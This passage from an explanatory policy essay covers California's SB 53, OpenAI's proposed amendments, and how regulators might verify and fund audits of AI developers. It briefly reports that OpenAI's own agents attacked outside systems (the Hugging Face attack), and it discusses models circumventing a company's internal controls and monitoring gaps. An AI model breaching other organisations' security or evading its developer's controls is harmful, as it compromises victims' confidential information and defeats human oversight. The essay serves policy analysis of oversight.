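OpenAI had asked for changes to SB 53 three months earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI once opposed the law but was the first major AI laboratory to ask for these changes. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger security throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

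The change would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, and it would bind OpenAI's competitors too. But the narrow definition of an incident would leave out an attack on the developer's own systems, which California alleges has also happened at OpenAI. A duty to monitor is also of limited use to outsiders unless someone checks the monitoring. OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack from outside, so its monitoring records alone would not have given a regulator an early warning.

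### Who checks, and who pays

Verification takes staff time and money, but an overseer can limit both by using quick checks widely and slow or expensive ones rarely. If a request for records takes an official half a day, 29 requests take about three weeks and 149 take about 15 weeks. A small regulator could compare documents for all answers, request records for 29, interview staff about the few that look wrong, and pay for one independent test. This would miss some false answers, but it would still give every company a reason to keep records, which is much of the benefit.

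People who can audit an AI developer are scarce, and developers hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. A third contributor now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves don't invalidate anyone's work, but an auditor who hopes for a job at Larkmoor has a reason to be lenient with it. If lawmakers require more audits than competent auditors can do, the market will probably come to resemble the SOC 2 market as critics describe it, where a few firms with few examiners sign large numbers of reports.

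The developer usually pays the auditor, who may then fear losing the client. Price competition makes this worse. DeepDelver reports that Delve lowered its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. A thorough examination would be hard to deliver at that price. In the *Journal of Accountancy*, auditors complain of intense pressure on fees, and the AICPA is considering a quality centre whose membership would identify careful firms.

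A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor itself and paying from a fund that all large developers contribute to. Larkmoor could then no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. But officials might choose someone who doesn't understand the technology, so the regulator would need some expertise of its own. Whoever chooses the auditor, the regulator could require auditors to publish what they tested, how many items they sampled and what failed, which would help readers spot a generic audit.

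Developers also object that outside checks would expose their secrets. xAI took this argument to federal court in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called California's training-data law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The objection is stronger against making companies publish information than against letting a regulator check it. A regulator that doubts one answer about testing can read one log at Larkmoor's office and publish only whether the log supports the answer. Larkmoor's methods stay private, although the public then has to trust the regulator's reading.

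Security reasons for secrecy are harder to dismiss, because a regulator that collected details of every successful attack would become a target for hackers. The regulator can reduce that risk by leaving the records where they are and keeping only the date of each test, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded.
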